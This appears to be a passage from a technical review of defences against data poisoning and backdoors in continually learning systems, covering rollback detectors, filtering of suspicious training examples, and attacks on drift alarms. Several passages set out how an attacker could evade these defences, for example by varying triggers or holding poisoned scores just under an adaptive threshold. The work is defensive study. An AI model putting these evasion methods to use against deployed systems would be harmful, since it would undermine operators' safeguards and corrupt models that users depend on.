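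During the delay, the operator can also train a separate copy of the system on the held data and test it before the update reaches users. This quarantine requires extra training and testing on top of the delay. It catches harm that the tests are designed to detect, but usually not a backdoor.

Rollback lets the system adapt immediately and corrects mistakes later. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each task, checking for poison after training, and restoring the saved model if the check fails. Checking accuracy on the new task isn't enough, because operators usually validate on part of the new data. If an attacker has blurred a whole class, the validation images for that class are blurred too. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models did reasonably well on this validation data but much worse on clean images, which the operator would not have had.

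Their detector instead measures how much training on a task changes the network's internal activity, adding up the changes layer by layer. It raises an alarm if the total grows faster than it did for a reference task at the start of the sequence. The operator has to know that this reference task is clean. They tested the detector on a set of tasks, 8% of which were poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned tasks caught | Overall accuracy of the detector | Implied share of clean tasks flagged |
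|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupts every class in the task | 80% | 92.3% | About 7% |
| Corrupts half the classes | 60% | 86.2% | About 12% |

A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time. In 1,000 tasks, the detector would catch 64 of 80 attacks of the first kind and wrongly flag about 61 clean tasks. For the second kind, which does more damage to later learning, it would catch 48 and wrongly flag about 106. Rolling back on every alarm would discard about as much legitimate learning as poison in the first case, and about twice as much in the second.

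Rollback also requires a saved version from before the attack. If an operator keeps daily copies for 30 days and discovers a backdoor planted 40 days ago, every copy contains it.

### Removing suspicious examples and recovering some of them

Discarding a whole task because of a few bad examples is wasteful. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, try to remove only the bad ones. Their system adds a small component for each task to a fixed, pretrained image network. Before training, it uses the fixed network to extract features from each image, then divides each class into two groups of images with similar features.

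The system treats the more tightly packed group as suspicious, because images with the same trigger tend to have similar features, while ordinary photographs of dogs vary. It keeps all the images in a class if the class is very small, or if the groups are fairly equal in size and the class isn't unusually large. It trains on the images it kept, then predicts new labels for the suspicious ones. It takes a suspicious image back only if training on it with the new label would change the classifier in nearly the same direction as training on a typical image of that class.

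With 5% of each task poisoned, the full defence kept the success rate of three kinds of backdoor at or below 1.2% on three data sets. In a test on CIFAR-100 with three random seeds, adding purification and relabelling raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.2% and cut the backdoor's success rate from 27.5% to almost zero.

The value of recovering the suspicious images is less clear. In a separate step-by-step experiment, training only on the retained images gave an accuracy of 55.7%. Extra training raised this to 61.8%, and recovery raised it to 90.7%. But in the three-seed test, the system did just as well without recovery, at 91.4%. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

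This defence assumes that the pretrained network is trustworthy and that poisoned data looks different from clean data in the network's features. An attacker could try to defeat the second assumption by varying the trigger so that the poisoned images don't form a tight group. The system also treats any label from outside the current task as suspicious, but this easy check isn't available in a stream where any class can arrive at any time.

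A genuine change may also look like poison. When a company launches a newsletter, thousands of nearly identical messages arrive at once, and a filter using the same method might set them aside as suspicious. Recovery could bring them back only if what the filter had already learned supported the right label, which is least likely for a new kind of message.

### Attacks on the alarm

Many systems that learn from streams use a drift alarm that goes off when the recent error rate rises, like the one in Gama and colleagues' experiments. An attacker can try to set off the alarm or keep it silent.

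Suppose a filter gets 5% of genuine mail wrong, and an alarm goes off when its measured error rate over the last 1,000 labels reaches 10%. If an attacker supplies 100 of those labels, all false, and the filter classifies those 100 messages correctly, the measured error rate rises to 14.5% and sets off the alarm. If the system then discards its old data and relearns from the next 200 messages, an attacker who supplies 100 of them controls half the new training set. Those 100 messages would have been 0.2% of a history of 50,000. If the system pauses its learning instead, it has the same weakness as the anomaly detector's halting rule.

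The attacker can silence the alarm by sending easy messages. Suppose a real change raises the error rate on genuine mail to 15%. If half of the last 1,000 messages are obvious spam from the attacker, all correctly labelled and caught, the measured rate is only 7.5%. None of his labels is false, so a defence that checks for false labels would not detect the attack.

An attacker can also raise the baseline gradually. In the practical version of task-to-task verification, Hu and Duan flag a task on CIFAR-10 if its score is more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five. An attacker who could control the score precisely might keep it just under the limit on every task and never trigger an alarm. Starting from a normal score of 1, the limit would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, 4.4, 6.1 and 8.6 over five poisoned tasks. The version in their proof uses a threshold that doesn't depend on recent scores,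 so it avoids this weakness.

Verified labels can protect an alarm from false labels and from floods of easy messages, provided the operator samples only from accounts known to be genuine. With 200 verified messages and a normal error rate of 5%, the measured rate typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so a rise to 15% would be obvious.
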